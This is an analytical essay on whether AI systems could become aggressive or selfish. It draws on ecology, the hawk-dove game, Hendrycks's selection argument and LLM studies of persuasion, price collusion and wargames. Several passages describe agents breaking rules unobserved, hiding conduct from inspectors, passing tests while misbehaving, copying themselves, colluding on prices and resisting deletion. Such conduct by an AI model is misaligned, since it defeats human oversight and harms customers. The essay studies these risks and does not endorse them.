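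Moravec wanted to show that machines could eliminate people merely by being better at business. His analogy depends on the South American animals having been outcompeted. If predators killed many of them, the outcome was no better for the animals, but the equivalent would be machines that attack people, and Moravec would need a reason to expect such attacks.

Moravec's few thousand years also look far too short. *Reviewing the Great American Biotic Interchange* (Freitas-Oliveira, Lima-Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) compiles 325 records of animals and plants that moved between North and South America. The earliest date from about 23 million years ago, long before the land bridge was complete, and movement increased as the climate cooled. Not all the South American natives vanished, either. Opossums, which are marsupials, spread north and now live as far away as Canada.

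Giant ground sloths and armoured glyptodonts lived alongside the northern immigrants until roughly 12,000 years ago. *Smilodon sabertooth bite marks* (2026) reports that researchers still can't tell whether human hunters, a changing climate or both killed off the sloths and glyptodonts. Notiomastodon, a relative of elephants whose ancestors had come from the north, died out in the same extinctions. If hunters were mainly responsible, the best example of a superior newcomer in South America would be humans, the example the argument started from.

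### How one species excludes another

Ecologists have a more careful version of Moravec's rule, called competitive exclusion. Freitas-Oliveira and colleagues explain that species with identical niches cannot coexist indefinitely because they need the same limited resources. A niche is roughly how a species gets what it needs to live, including what it eats and where. In the 1930s the Russian biologist Georgy Gause grew two species of the single-celled organism Paramecium in the same tubes, and one died out. When he grew the losing species with a third that fed in a different part of the tube, both survived.

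The standard equations come from Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra, who worked on them separately in the 1920s:

d*N*₁/d*t* = *r*₁*N*₁ × (1 − (*N*₁ + *aN*₂) / *K*₁)

d*N*₂/d*t* = *r*₂*N*₂ × (1 − (*N*₂ + *bN*₁) / *K*₂)

Here *N*₁ and *N*₂ are the sizes of the two populations, and *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the rates at which they grow when there is plenty of room. *K*₁ and *K*₂ are the carrying capacities, the numbers each species could sustain if it lived alone. *a* is how much of the first species' room one member of the second takes up, and *b* is the reverse. Each population grows while it has room left and shrinks when its room is overfilled.

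Suppose the first species has a carrying capacity of 100 and the second has 150, and that *b* is 0.5. If *a* is 1, a full population of the second species takes up 150 places, but the environment has only 100 for the first, so the first shrinks. A full population of the first takes up only 50 of the second's 150 places, so the second can always grow back. The first species dies out and the second settles at 150.

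If *a* is only 0.4, perhaps because the two species eat partly different food, a full population of the second takes up 60 of the first's 100 places. This leaves room for the first to recover. The populations settle at 50 and 125, where both environments are exactly full, since 50 + 0.4 × 125 = 100 and 125 + 0.5 × 50 = 150.

In this example the first species survives as long as *a* is below *K*₁/*K*₂, or two thirds. The growth rates affect how quickly it dies out but not whether it does. A species could disappear without either one attacking the other. Even if the first species survives, it can end up with half the population it would have had alone.

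Even a small overlap may endanger the first species if the second keeps expanding. With *a* still at 0.4, the first species dies out once the second's carrying capacity reaches 250. Animals can't usually raise their own carrying capacity by much, but machines could do it by building more power stations and data centres.

The equations also allow the established species to win. If *a* is 1 and *b* is 2, whichever species is already numerous when the other arrives will survive and keep the other out. A newcomer that is superior in some respect may therefore still fail to get in. People are the established species on earth, and unlike the marsupials, they can use laws and taxes to limit machines.

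### What people and machines compete for

The niches of people and machines differ. Machines need no food, fresh air or fertile soil, and people want computer chips mainly for what the chips do. Data centres can stand in deserts. Moravec (1993) expected automated companies to move to places that people find too hot, cold, dry, poisonous or remote. The more they did so, the lower *a* would be.

The human and machine niches overlap in their use of land and energy. Crops store roughly 1% of the sunlight that falls on a field, while ordinary solar panels turn about 20% of it into electricity, so the same field can supply around 20 times as much energy to machines as to people. A human body runs on about 100 watts, and a single high-end AI chip can draw 1,000. Whether farmland would go to machines depends on what the machines' owners could earn from the power, and they would presumably use cheaper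 land first.

Money can make people and AI systems compete for resources much more than their physical needs suggest. Two species that eat different food don't compete for it, but in a market the same money can buy a wheat field or a data centre. In the passage that Joy quotes, Moravec expected robotic industries to compete with one another for matter, energy and space, and so drive prices beyond human reach. This could happen without the robots deliberately competing with people or even noticing them.

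People who live on wages have the most to lose from this, because comparative advantage does not guarantee that their wages will pay for food. The equations leave out that people can own the machines or tax them, whereas a marsupial that lost its prey had nothing else to live on. If machines grew food for people, or income from the machines paid for it, *a* could even be negative, meaning that more machines would let the earth support more people.

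Moravec's plan for supporting people relied heavily on taxes. In *Robot*, he wrote that governments could support people "in high style" on the products of robot labour, perhaps for a long while. In *The Age of Robots*, he had proposed gradually lowering the retirement age towards birth and taxing robot companies to fund the pensions. Robots would have no vote, and their builders would design them to respect the law. Law-abiding companies would act together against any that broke it. Unlimited growth would take place only in space.

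The plan has weak points, some of which Moravec saw himself. A community that taxed robot companies too heavily would drive them elsewhere. Companies trying to sell things would also study human psychology so closely that they could steer people the way adults redirect toddlers. Moravec mentions this as a side effect of good service, but it threatens the whole plan, because people who vote as the companies want can't be relied on to keep taxing them.

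Moving the growth into space might not keep the niches apart forever either. Elon University's collection of old technology predictions includes Moravec's warning that if a company went bankrupt and left its robots unsupervised in space, they would become "superintelligent wildlife" and turn all the local materials into more machines.

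## What it means to call a machine aggressive

Moravec's robots would ruin people by outbidding them for land, without attacking anyone. Whether that makes them aggressive depends on what the word means, and people use it loosely. Noba's *Aggression and Violence*, a psychology teaching text, notes that people call a pushy salesperson aggressive even though the salesperson doesn't want to hurt the customer.

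### A definition that fits machines

Psychologists use the word more strictly. *Human Aggression* (Anderson and Bushman, 2002) defines aggression as behaviour towards another individual with the immediate intent to cause harm. The aggressor must believe that the behaviour will harm the target and that the target wants to avoid it. This excludes accidents and the pain a dentist causes. Violence is aggression that aims at extreme harm, such as death, so a child who pushes another off a tricycle is aggressive but not violent.

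Harm must be the immediate aim of an aggressive act but need not be the final one. A robber threatens a shopkeeper to get money and might gladly get it some other way, while someone who starts a fight may want only to hurt the other person. Anderson and Bushman count both as aggressors, so a machine could be aggressive without hating anyone.

It is hard to say what a machine intends or believes. A practical substitute is to ask whether the harm it causes helps its plan succeed. Suppose a mining robot burns crops to make farmers leave their land. The harm is part of the plan, because if the crops survived, the farmers would stay and the plan would fail. If sparks from the robot's engine set the crops alight instead, the harm is a side effect, because the plan would work just as well if the crops didn't burn.

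Aggressiveness is the disposition to harm or override others as part of a plan when milder options are open. This is broader than the psychologists' definition because it includes overriding others. A machine that takes land after the owner has refused to sell is therefore aggressive, even if nobody gets hurt. Moravec's robots only outbid people, so they are not aggressive, although people could still starve.

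People easily confuse aggressiveness with malice, persistence, obedience and ability. A robber may be aggressive without bearing the shopkeeper any malice. A program that plans delivery routes pursues its goal persistently without harming anyone. A pilot who bombs a bridge under orders may be a gentle person. But orders usually leave some discretion, and the pilot's own inclination shows in how they use it. A gentle pilot might wait for the bridge to clear if the mission allows it.

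### Hot and cold aggression

Psychologists distinguish reactive aggression, an angry and impulsive response to provocation, from proactive aggression, which is planned and aims at some gain. Punching another driver over a parking space is reactive, while ambushing a security van is proactive. *Virtual Reality for Aggression Assessment* treats them as separate dimensions, so a person can be high in one and low in the other. The distinction is not always clear. Anderson and Bushman note that even a furious attack may serve to discourage further provocation, and *Neuropsychological assessment of aggressive offenders* reports that researchers dispute the strict division because one person can show both kinds.

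Richard Wrangham, a primatologist at Harvard, thinks the distinction between reactive and proactive aggression settles an old argument about whether people are naturally peaceful or violent. In *Two types of aggression in human evolution* (2018), he argues that people are low in reactive aggression (strangers can share a crowded bus without a fight) and high in proactive aggression (people plan wars). In *Hypotheses for the Evolution of Reduced Reactive Aggression* (2019), he estimates that aggressive conflict within groups is 100 to 1,000 times less frequent among humans than among wild chimpanzees and bonobos. However, chimpanzees and mobile hunter-gatherers die in attacks between groups at broadly similar rates.

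Wrangham argues that language allowed weaker men to agree on a time and place to kill a bully, which chimpanzees cannot do. Over some 300,000 years, he suggests, these executions left hot-tempered men with fewer descendants. If so, planned killing made people calmer. Wrangham concedes that the timing of language is speculative and that the idea is hard to test.

*Chimpanzees are not more aggressive than bonobos but target sexes differently* (Bryon, Roth and colleagues, 2026) analysed 3,243 aggressive acts in 22 zoo groups and found no overall difference between the two species, although Wrangham describes bonobos as the less reactive. Groups of the same species differed a great deal. But nobody has reported bonobos ganging up to kill a member of their own group, as chimpanzees sometimes do, and Wrangham's figures put people far below both apes. The zoo study therefore weakens his account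 of bonobos more than his account of people.

A machine can behave reactively without feeling anger. An air-defence system that fires within a second of detecting an apparent attack responds to provocation immediately and without a plan, and a false alarm can trigger it. Designers can reduce this danger by adding a delay or a second check, if the army using the system can safely wait. Language models might also imitate anger and revenge, since human writing contains many examples of both.

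Proactive aggression suits a planning machine better, because it requires only a comparison of options. In Harvard Gazette's *How violence pointed to virtue* (2019), Wrangham says that chimpanzees attack when they are confident of killing safely, for example when they outnumber a victim by five to one. Observers have documented more than 60 such killings, and no attacker was hurt. He expects little violence of this kind where power is balanced. A machine that judged its chances well might likewise stay peaceful for years and attack once the odds were overwhelmingly in its favour. Its good behaviour while power was balanced would then be weak evidence that it was not inclined to attack.

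### Which people to compare machines with

Whether machines will be more aggressive than people depends on which people they are compared with. A typical person rarely hits or threatens anyone and is the natural comparison for an assistant that answers emails. A soldier kills when ordered to, so comparing a combat drone with a civilian would not show whether it was more aggressive than the soldier it replaced. Firms routinely sue and undercut one another but seldom use force, whereas states threaten force fairly often and sometimes use it. An AI negotiator that behaved exactly as governments do would be far more aggressive than a typical person but no more aggressive than the diplomats it replaced.

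The fairest comparison for an AI system is usually with whoever would otherwise do the job, given the same orders and information. The number of decisions also matters. A system that used force wrongly once in a million decisions might seem restrained, but if its copies made a billion decisions a day, they would do so 1,000 times a day.

### Four hard cases

A simple guided missile exists to do harm, but it has no milder option after launch, so any aggressiveness belongs to whoever fired it. By contrast, a drone that circles over a battlefield and chooses between striking and flying home could strike more or less readily, and a tester could measure how readily it does so.

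A chess program is not aggressive, however hard it attacks, because its opponent agreed to play and can lose only what the rules put at stake. The program also cannot do anything except choose moves. A more general system might hack into the opponent's computer and change the position of the pieces. That would be aggressive, because the system could have kept playing by the rules and risked losing.

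A shop's pricing program can ruin a rival by passing on low costs. The rival's failure is then a side effect, since the low price would be profitable even if the rival survived. If the program instead sells below cost so that it can raise prices once the rival has gone, the plan works only because the rival is harmed. Competition law draws a similar line when it forbids predatory pricing. A simple program that learns predatory pricing by trial and error, with no representation of the rival, is harder to classify. Anderson and Bushman's definition would not count it as aggressive, because it has no beliefs about anyone, but a test of whether the harm helps the plan would. That test is more useful to a regulator, who has to deal with the same damage whether or not the program has beliefs.

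An instruction to "win at any cost" permits a language model to harm others but does not require it. If the model harms others only when it cannot win otherwise, much of the aggressiveness comes from the instruction. If it harms them when it could have won just as easily by fair means, the aggressiveness comes from the model. Testers can separate these two sources by running the same task with and without the phrase, much as researchers vary the stated objectives in wargames.

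### The hawk-dove game

How much animals or people fight depends on what they stand to lose as well as on their temperament. Biologists worked out the connection while trying to explain why animals with dangerous weapons seldom use them on their own kind. Male snakes of many species, for example, wrestle without biting. *The Logic of Animal Conflict* (Maynard Smith and Price, 1973) used computer simulations to show that such restraint can benefit the individual animal as well as the species. *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests* (Maynard Smith and Parker, 1976) then gave a formula for a simpler version with two strategies, the hawk-dove game.

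Two animals compete for a prize worth *V*. A Hawk fights until it either wins *V* or is injured and loses *C*. A Dove makes a show of strength but retreats if the other attacks. When two Hawks meet, each is equally likely to win or be injured, so each averages (*V* − *C*)/2. When a Hawk meets a Dove, the Hawk gets *V* and the Dove gets nothing. Two Doves average *V*/2 each.

If a share *p* of the population are Hawks, the average gains are:

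Hawk: *p*(*V* − *C*)/2 + (1 − *p*)*V*

Dove: (1 − *p*)*V*/2

Whichever strategy gains more leaves more offspring and spreads. When *C* is greater than *V*, the population settles at *p* = *V*/*C*, where the two gains are equal. Otherwise, Hawks take over completely. The table shows the results for a prize of 2.

| Cost of an injury | Stable share of Hawks | Meetings that become fights | Average cost of injuries per meeting |
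|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20% | 4% | 0.4 |
| 4 | 50% | 25% | 1.0 |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 2.0 |
| 0.4 | 100% | 100% | 0.4 |

As each injury does less harm, total harm at first rises, because the number of fights grows faster than the harm per fight shrinks. Total harm starts to fall only after every meeting has become a fight.

*The Evolution of Overconfidence* (2009) found that hawkish strategies can win even where a fight does more harm than the prize is worth, and that animals that somewhat overrate their own strength can beat both Hawks and Doves. A machine that overestimated its chances might therefore start fights that were not worth the risk.

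### What cheap machines change

Replacing crewed weapons with machines can reduce the money and lives lost when one is destroyed. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024) describes plans for uncrewed fighters and bombers at a tenth to a hundredth of the price of crewed aircraft. The loss is even smaller for a program that its owner can restore from a backup. The program that won the AlphaDogfight Trials made head-on attacks partly because it lost only points in a crash. In the hawk-dove game, lowering the penalty for injury from 10 to 1 raises the share of Hawks in the population from 20% to 100%.

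Governments already treat the loss of a machine as minor. Lin-Greenberg (2022) recalls in *Wargame of Drones* that Turkey shot down a Russian drone in October 2015 and Russia publicly ignored it. When Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet a month later, Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. Lin-Greenberg also ran wargames in which national security professionals responded to the loss of an American aircraft, and the scenarios differed only in whether it had a crew. Every team proposed retaliatory strikes for a crewed aircraft and none did for a drone, according to the Pardee School's *The Remote Revolution*.

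The same attitude makes machines more tempting targets. In one of Lin-Greenberg's surveys, officers were five times as likely to shoot down a drone as an equally threatening crewed aircraft. His 2025 book concludes that drones bring "more but milder conflicts". Amer Alnajar, who reviewed it, objects that Lin-Greenberg never works out whether this means more or less violence overall. The hawk-dove table suggests it could be either, depending on how small losses become compared with the value of what the two sides are fighting over. The evidence is also limited, since only 28 professionals took part in the book's wargames.

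People made all of these decisions, so the results show how human restraint changes when machines are cheap. Lin-Greenberg says in the MIT News article *How drones are altering contemporary warfare* that the effect of greater autonomy is still an open question. A machine that chose for itself would consider the value of what it might lose only if its training gave it a reason to.

The standard game also assumes that fighting causes both sides equal losses. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) describes armies' growing demand for cheap drones that can destroy tanks, air defences or aircraft carriers worth vastly more. If one side's losses are worth less than the prize and the other's are worth more, the first side does best to fight every time, and the second does best to give way. The side with the drones would then take every prize with few fights, so anyone who judged its aggressiveness by counting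 battles would think it peaceful.

Retaliation can remove the advantage of attacking. Maynard Smith and Price's simulation awarded 60 points for winning and deducted 100 for a serious injury. Its strategies included Retaliators, which normally fight only if attacked, and Bullies, which attack but flee from an opponent that keeps fighting back. In a population of Retaliators, a Retaliator averaged 29 points per contest, a Bully about 12 and a Hawk −18. The population was stable because no other strategy did better than retaliating.

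Retaliation for an attack by cheap machines works only if it harms something the attacker values. Shooting down a cheap drone achieves little, but the victim can strike the base that launched it or impose sanctions on its owner. To retaliate against a system that acted on its own behalf, people would need to be able to delete its copies or cut off its computing power.

A population of Retaliators can still lose its protection. A Mouse, which never fights, does just as well among Retaliators, so Mice can become more common by chance. Once they exceed 7% of the population, an occasional unprovoked attack to see who fights back becomes the better strategy. Similarly, if people stopped responding to small encroachments by machines, machines would gain by testing them. Maynard Smith and Parker add that a population can settle into a mixture of Hawks and Bullies instead, depending on how its members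 behaved at the start.

Maynard Smith and Price found two large changes that would make constant fighting stable. The first was raising the chance that a single dangerous blow causes serious injury from 10% to 90%, which gives an advantage to whoever strikes first. A cyberattack that disables an opponent's defences all at once would have much the same effect. The second was making retreat as harmful as a serious injury. Retreat would be that harmful to a system that aimed to stay switched on and predicted that its owners would delete it after a defeat.

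Opponents can also avoid a fight by following a convention. Maynard Smith and Parker show that animals can settle a contest by letting whichever found the prize first keep it, even if the latecomer is just as strong. Machines could follow similar property rules, and would then fight mainly when they disagreed about which had the better claim.

### What testers can count

Since nobody can observe a disposition directly, testers have to infer it from behaviour. The table lists four things they could record.

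| Measure | What to record | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| First use of force | Whether the system attacks before anyone attacks it | An order to attack, or a false alarm |
| Escalation beyond stated intent | Whether it acts more severely than it said it would | Bad planning, or a change in circumstances |
| Refusal to concede | Whether it carries on when giving way would cost it less | A misjudgement of its chances |
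| Deception for gain | Whether it misleads others into giving something up | An honest mistake |

Deception is the most doubtful of these. *Neuropsychological assessment of aggressive offenders* counts robbery as an aggressive crime but not fraud. Fraud overrides the victim's choice, so it fits the broader definition, but testers would do well to report deception separately from force and threats.

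*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), for example, counted the posturing, violent and nuclear actions that language models took when they played nations in a wargame. With the default settings, each nation took an average of 32 actions per game, of which 0.08 were nuclear. That is one nuclear action for every 12 or 13 times a model played a nation. The averages came from only ten games, so a few unusual games could change the nuclear figure considerably.

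Violent escalation fell by more than 80% when the researchers either made the model's choices less random or prompted it to reflect on de-escalation. A count of violent escalations therefore describes a model together with its settings and instructions.

Counts also leave out how much a system would have to give up to avoid doing harm. A tester could offer it an attack worth 100 points and a peaceful option worth less, then raise the value of the peaceful option until the system takes it. A system that chooses peace at 40 points is much less aggressive than one that switches only at 95. The human baseline would be the point at which people switched when playing the same game with the same orders and information.

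## Competition and natural selection among AI systems

In the hawk-dove game, Hawks become common whenever fighting leaves them more offspring than retreating would. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety argues that AI will undergo similar selection because companies and armed forces will copy whichever systems do best against rivals. He expects these systems to tend to be selfish. If he is right, AI systems could become dangerous without any developer intending it.

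### Three conditions for natural selection

Natural selection does not need genes or living things. In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin described three conditions that are enough for it to occur:

1. Variation: individuals differ from one another.
2. Retention: later generations resemble earlier ones.
3. Differential fitness: some variants leave more copies than others.

Hendrycks argues that AI systems meet all three conditions. Companies build many different models, and customers give them different goals, tools and limits. Developers reuse data and training methods, so even a model trained from scratch resembles its predecessors. Customers adopt the cheaper and more accurate systems, and rival developers imitate those systems. Web browsers went through a similar process. Chrome spread because people liked its features, Internet Explorer lost users, and Microsoft later built a browser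 on the technology behind Chrome. That took years, but programs that rewrote their own code could pass through many generations in an hour.

The three conditions imply only that selection will happen. To predict what it will produce, Hendrycks looks at the limits that owners place on their agents. Suppose one company tells its agent never to break the law, and another tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent can do everything the first can, and it can also break the law when that is profitable and nobody is looking. It therefore earns slightly more, and other companies copy it, perhaps without knowing how it makes the extra money. This assumes that the second agent can judge well when breaking the law is safe. A careless agent could ruin its owner, and companies would then prefer the one that always obeys the law.

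Human oversight can weaken in a similar way. People check an agent's work carefully at first, find nothing wrong for months, and stop checking to save money. An agent that is hard to remove, such as one that handles all of a company's payments, also tends to last longer.

Armed forces face a harsher choice. In Hendrycks's hypothetical war, leaders expect a 10% chance of losing control of their weapons if they make the weapons more autonomous, but certain defeat if they don't and the enemy does. They might reasonably accept the risk. Real leaders would not know either probability, but those who overestimated the enemy's progress would feel the same pressure.

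### Selfish without being aggressive

Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish when it spreads a system's own design, often while harming others, whether or not the system intends this. The lancet liver fluke, a parasite, acts selfishly but without malice when it makes an infected ant climb to the top of a blade of grass, where a grazing animal eats the ant and becomes the fluke's next host. A male lion that kills a rival's cubs is also selfish in this sense, because their mother can then bear his cubs sooner.

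Hendrycks defines selfishness very broadly, so that it also covers a program that takes over a clerk's job or makes an app harder to put down. The clerk's loss is a side effect, so the program is not aggressive. Selection for selfishness would make machines aggressive only where harming or overriding people helped their designs to spread, and a design can also spread by pleasing its customers. Hendrycks accepts part of this, noting that selfishness does not always involve seeking power or self-preservation.

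Hendrycks doesn't expect pleasing people to remain the best strategy for AI systems. Animals mostly help relatives, partners who can return the favour, and members of their own group. Machines far more capable than people would gain little from human favours. They would also have more in common with one another than with people, and might work better in groups without people. They could therefore come to help one another and disregard people. Hendrycks also doubts that greater intelligence would make them moral, because a machine might work out what is right and still not do it.

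### How fast a small advantage spreads

George Price, who wrote *The Logic of Animal Conflict* with Maynard Smith, published a general equation for selection in 1970:

Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*) / *w̄* + E(*w* × Δ*z*) / *w̄*

Here *z* is a trait, *w* is the number of copies an individual leaves, and a bar marks an average. The left side is the change in the average trait from one generation to the next. The covariance, Cov(*w*, *z*), measures selection and is positive when individuals with more of the trait leave more copies. The other term measures changes that happen during copying. In that term, E means the average over all individuals, and Δ*z* is the difference in *z* between an individual and its copies.

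Suppose half of all agents break a certain rule when nobody is watching, and companies make an average of 1.1 copies of each rule-breaker and 1 copy of each other agent. Let *z* be 1 for rule-breakers and 0 for the rest, so *z̄* is the rule-breakers' share. The average number of copies, *w̄*, is 1.05. The covariance is the average of *w* × *z* minus the product of the two averages, which is 0.55 − 1.05 × 0.5 = 0.025. If copies are exact, the last term is zero and the share rises by 0.025/1.05, or about 0.024, from 50% to 52.4% in one round. After ten rounds there are 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6, rule-breakers for every other agent, so their share is about 72%.

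If penalties cut the rule-breakers' rate from 1.1 to 0.95 copies per round, their share falls instead, to about 37% after ten rounds. Inspectors could achieve this by catching and withdrawing about 14% of rule-breakers each round. But an agent that hid its conduct well enough to halve that risk would leave about 1.02 copies per round, so it would spread while clumsier rule-breakers died out. Hendrycks gives the example of Volkswagen, which installed software that changed how its cars' engines ran during emissions tests, so the cars passed but polluted more on the road.

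Developers could respond by retraining the agents, and the last term of the equation measures the effect. If retraining turned one in 20 of the rule-breakers' copies into agents that obey, that term would be about −0.026 in the first round, slightly outweighing the gain from selection. The rule-breakers' share would then fall gradually to 45%. To eliminate rule-breaking, developers would have to correct more than one in 11 of their copies. All these figures depend on an invented 10% advantage. Nobody knows the real advantage, and it might shrink as rule-breaking became common and customers grew wary.

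### Breeders and feral machines

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich compare AI developers to dog breeders. Dog breeding meets Lewontin's conditions just as well as selection in the wild does, yet it has made many breeds gentle, because people kill aggressive dogs or stop them from breeding. We therefore can't tell from the conditions alone whether selection will produce aggressive or gentle animals. Boudry and Friederich object that Hendrycks uses a broad definition of natural selection to show that AI will undergo it, and then draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection in the wild. They don't claim that deliberate selection is always safe. People have also bred vicious dogs, and an army could select for lethal machines.

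Products can become safer in a competitive market. Airlines compete partly on safety, and security failures exposed by the 1988 Lockerbie bombing helped bankrupt Pan Am. Nuclear power also became safer under strict regulation. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that developers select AI for satisfying its users, which makes it submissive and sycophantic. On this view, the danger is that AI will reinforce people's unrealistic beliefs rather than try to dominate them.

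Hendrycks had anticipated the comparison with breeding. He replies that developers choose under pressure, so they mostly select whatever keeps them competitive. If one company removes a harmful but profitable trait, another can keep it. By the time the harm is obvious, customers may depend on the system too heavily to give it up. An agent that understands how people test it can also behave well until the test is over. Boudry and Friederich answer that an agent would hide selfish aims only if it already had some, so deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. That is a fair point about intentions, but a system that happens to misbehave only in situations testers never examine will pass their tests without intending to deceive them, and developers will copy it.

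Whether AI follows the example of aviation depends largely on who is harmed when something goes wrong. Passengers die in air crashes, so they avoid dangerous airlines. But a shop whose AI agent misleads customers profits from this, and the customers don't decide whether it keeps the agent. Deliberate selection protects people only if those who choose the systems also suffer the harm, or if the law makes them pay for it.

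In 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels warned about AI systems that can evolve. According to Boudry's discussion of their paper in Quillette, *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), they distinguish breeder scenarios, where people control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, where nobody does. They think that breeding AI is riskier than breeding animals. Animal breeders selected for traits that did not help animals escape, whereas AI developers select for intelligence, which does help systems escape, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*. Any imperfect control would also favour the systems best at evading it, much as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. The systems would not have to be very intelligent, since the rabies virus manipulates mammals without intelligence.

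Boudry replied that Müller, Steels and Szathmáry had overstated how close such evolution is. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), they answered that people can judge complex AI systems only by their outward behaviour, and so may miss rare but catastrophic failures. They also cited experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions or by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry responded that dog breeders could also judge only by outward behaviour. He added that a deployed language model has nothing at stake when it appears to deceive someone, because its future spread does not depend on whether the deception works.

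That last claim seems too strong. If a model's flattery keeps customers paying, its developer has a reason to reuse the training that produced it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) calls training the most obvious selection pressure on today's leading systems, and adds that selection could matter more in future as developers and users replace systems based on how well they perform. Boudry's argument about timing is stronger. Evolution in the wild would take many generations of varied copies competing without human control, so a program that copies itself in an experiment is not yet evolving in that way. Müller and colleagues agree that the copying so far did not result from evolution.

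### Competing for an audience

Researchers can test on a small scale what competition does to AI systems. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over simulated audiences. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news stories. For each product, candidate or story, a model wrote two messages, and GPT-4o-mini simulated 20 people with different backgrounds who chose the one they preferred. El and Zou trained the model that wrote the messages on the majority's choices and, in one version of the experiment, also on the audience's reasons.

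They used 1,024 items for training in each task and another 1,024 for testing. They then used GPT-4o to check the messages for false or harmful content. The table gives the share of messages it flagged before and after the version of training that included the audience's reasons.

| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
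| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Populist rhetoric in campaign statements | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour in posts | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| Disinformation in posts | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Nine of the ten rates rose, even when the models were instructed to stay truthful. The increases are less dramatic than the paper's summary makes them sound. Its figure of 188.6% more disinformation on social media is Qwen's rise from 1.7% to 4.8%, and Llama's rate in the same task fell. Dishonesty also did not clearly win customers. After training, Qwen made more false claims about products, but its pitches beat the original model's only 50.5% of the time.

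Llama's trained version did better, winning about 56% of its sales contests. El and Zou also showed people pairs of descriptions, one from each version, and people preferred the trained version's in 520 of 925 cases, again about 56%. The simulated audience was therefore a reasonable guide to what real buyers like. But the test compared two versions of a model and included no human copywriters, so it can't show whether models under commercial pressure mislead people more than salespeople do.

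### Setting prices

Rivals can also do well by competing less. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had language models set prices for competing products. In the original experiments, two agents running on GPT-4 each chose a price in each of 300 rounds, after seeing the results of earlier rounds. They quickly reached higher prices and profits than economic theory predicts for competing firms, although nobody had told them to collude. Apparently harmless changes to the wording of their instructions greatly affected how far prices rose.

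The agents kept prices high partly to avoid starting a price war. Suppose two shops sell a drink that they buy for $1, and 100 customers a day go to the cheaper shop or split evenly if the prices are equal. At $2, each shop makes a profit of $50 a day. A shop that cuts its price to $1.90 makes $90 a day until its rival responds, but if the resulting price war ends at $1.10, both shops make $5 a day. An owner who expects this will leave the price at $2, even without speaking to the rival.

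Older pricing programs could also learn to do this, but *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) explains that they often needed long training and that competitors could exploit them. Language models work from ordinary written instructions, so a shop could start using one straight away. Language models can also collude in other ways. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents that chose how much of several goods to sell divided the market among themselves.

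These agents competed less aggressively with each other, so customers paid higher prices. Karnofsky had to assume that rivals' AI systems would coordinate against people. The pricing experiments show a mild form of such coordination, which arose because each agent pursued its own owner's profit. This coordination is hard to outlaw because competition law mainly forbids agreements, and these agents may never make one.

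Fish and colleagues measured prices against a theoretical standard, so their results can't show whether the agents overcharged more than human managers would. In 2004, the economist Steffen Huck and colleagues found that people in laboratory markets also sometimes colluded when there were two firms, but rarely when there were four or more.

### Repeated games

In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. For *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran tournaments of this game in which players met repeatedly and successful strategies became more common. Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic faced classic strategies such as Tit-for-Tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies its opponent's last move. The models made nearly 32,000 decisions and explained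 each one in writing.

Google's Gemini models exploited cooperative opponents and retaliated against those that betrayed them. OpenAI's models kept cooperating, which was disastrous when their opponents were hostile. Anthropic's Claude was the most likely to resume cooperating after a betrayal. Different developers had therefore produced models that behaved differently, as Boudry and Friederich would expect. But the results also support Hendrycks, because the more cooperative strategy lost in a hostile population.

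Payne and Alloui-Cros varied the chance that a match would end after each round, which affects whether betrayal is a sensible strategy. Under the usual scoring, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both betray, while a lone betrayer gets 5 and the victim gets 0. Suppose the opponent cooperates until it is betrayed, then betrays in every later round. If the match has a 10% chance of ending after each round, it lasts ten rounds on average, and constant cooperation earns an average of 30 points while constant betrayal earns 14. If the chance is 75%, cooperation earns 4 points on average and betrayal about 5.3. A player that betrays in short matches may therefore simply be responding to their length, and the models' written explanations often discussed how long a match was likely to last.

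In laboratory experiments, the economists Pedro Dal Bó and Guillaume Fréchette have found that people also cooperate more when a game is likely to continue. But the tournaments pitted models against programs and one another, so they don't show whether people would have been more or less ruthless in the same position.

How aggressive AI systems become depends on the kind of competition as well as its intensity. *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (2026) describes a simulated world in which language models were not told how to behave. When they had to compete to survive, attacks made up 9% to 14% of their actions even under moderate pressure. When their survival was assured but they competed for mates, they never attacked. The models may have been imitating human writing about hunger and courtship, but the result still counts against the idea that competition always makes them violent.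 It is unclear whether 9% is high, because there are no figures for people in the same world.

### Running a shop

An agent running a simulated business can misbehave in more ways than one choosing between two moves. In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), from the company Andon Labs, a model runs a vending machine. It researches products, emails suppliers and checks its money, while a second agent stocks the machine, collects the cash and sets prices. Models started with $500, and the best one at the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, finished with an average of about $2,200. The one person who tried the task finished with $844. Such direct comparisons with humans are rare, but one attempt by one person is very weak evidence, and the person's score doesn't measure how people behave towards suppliers and customers.

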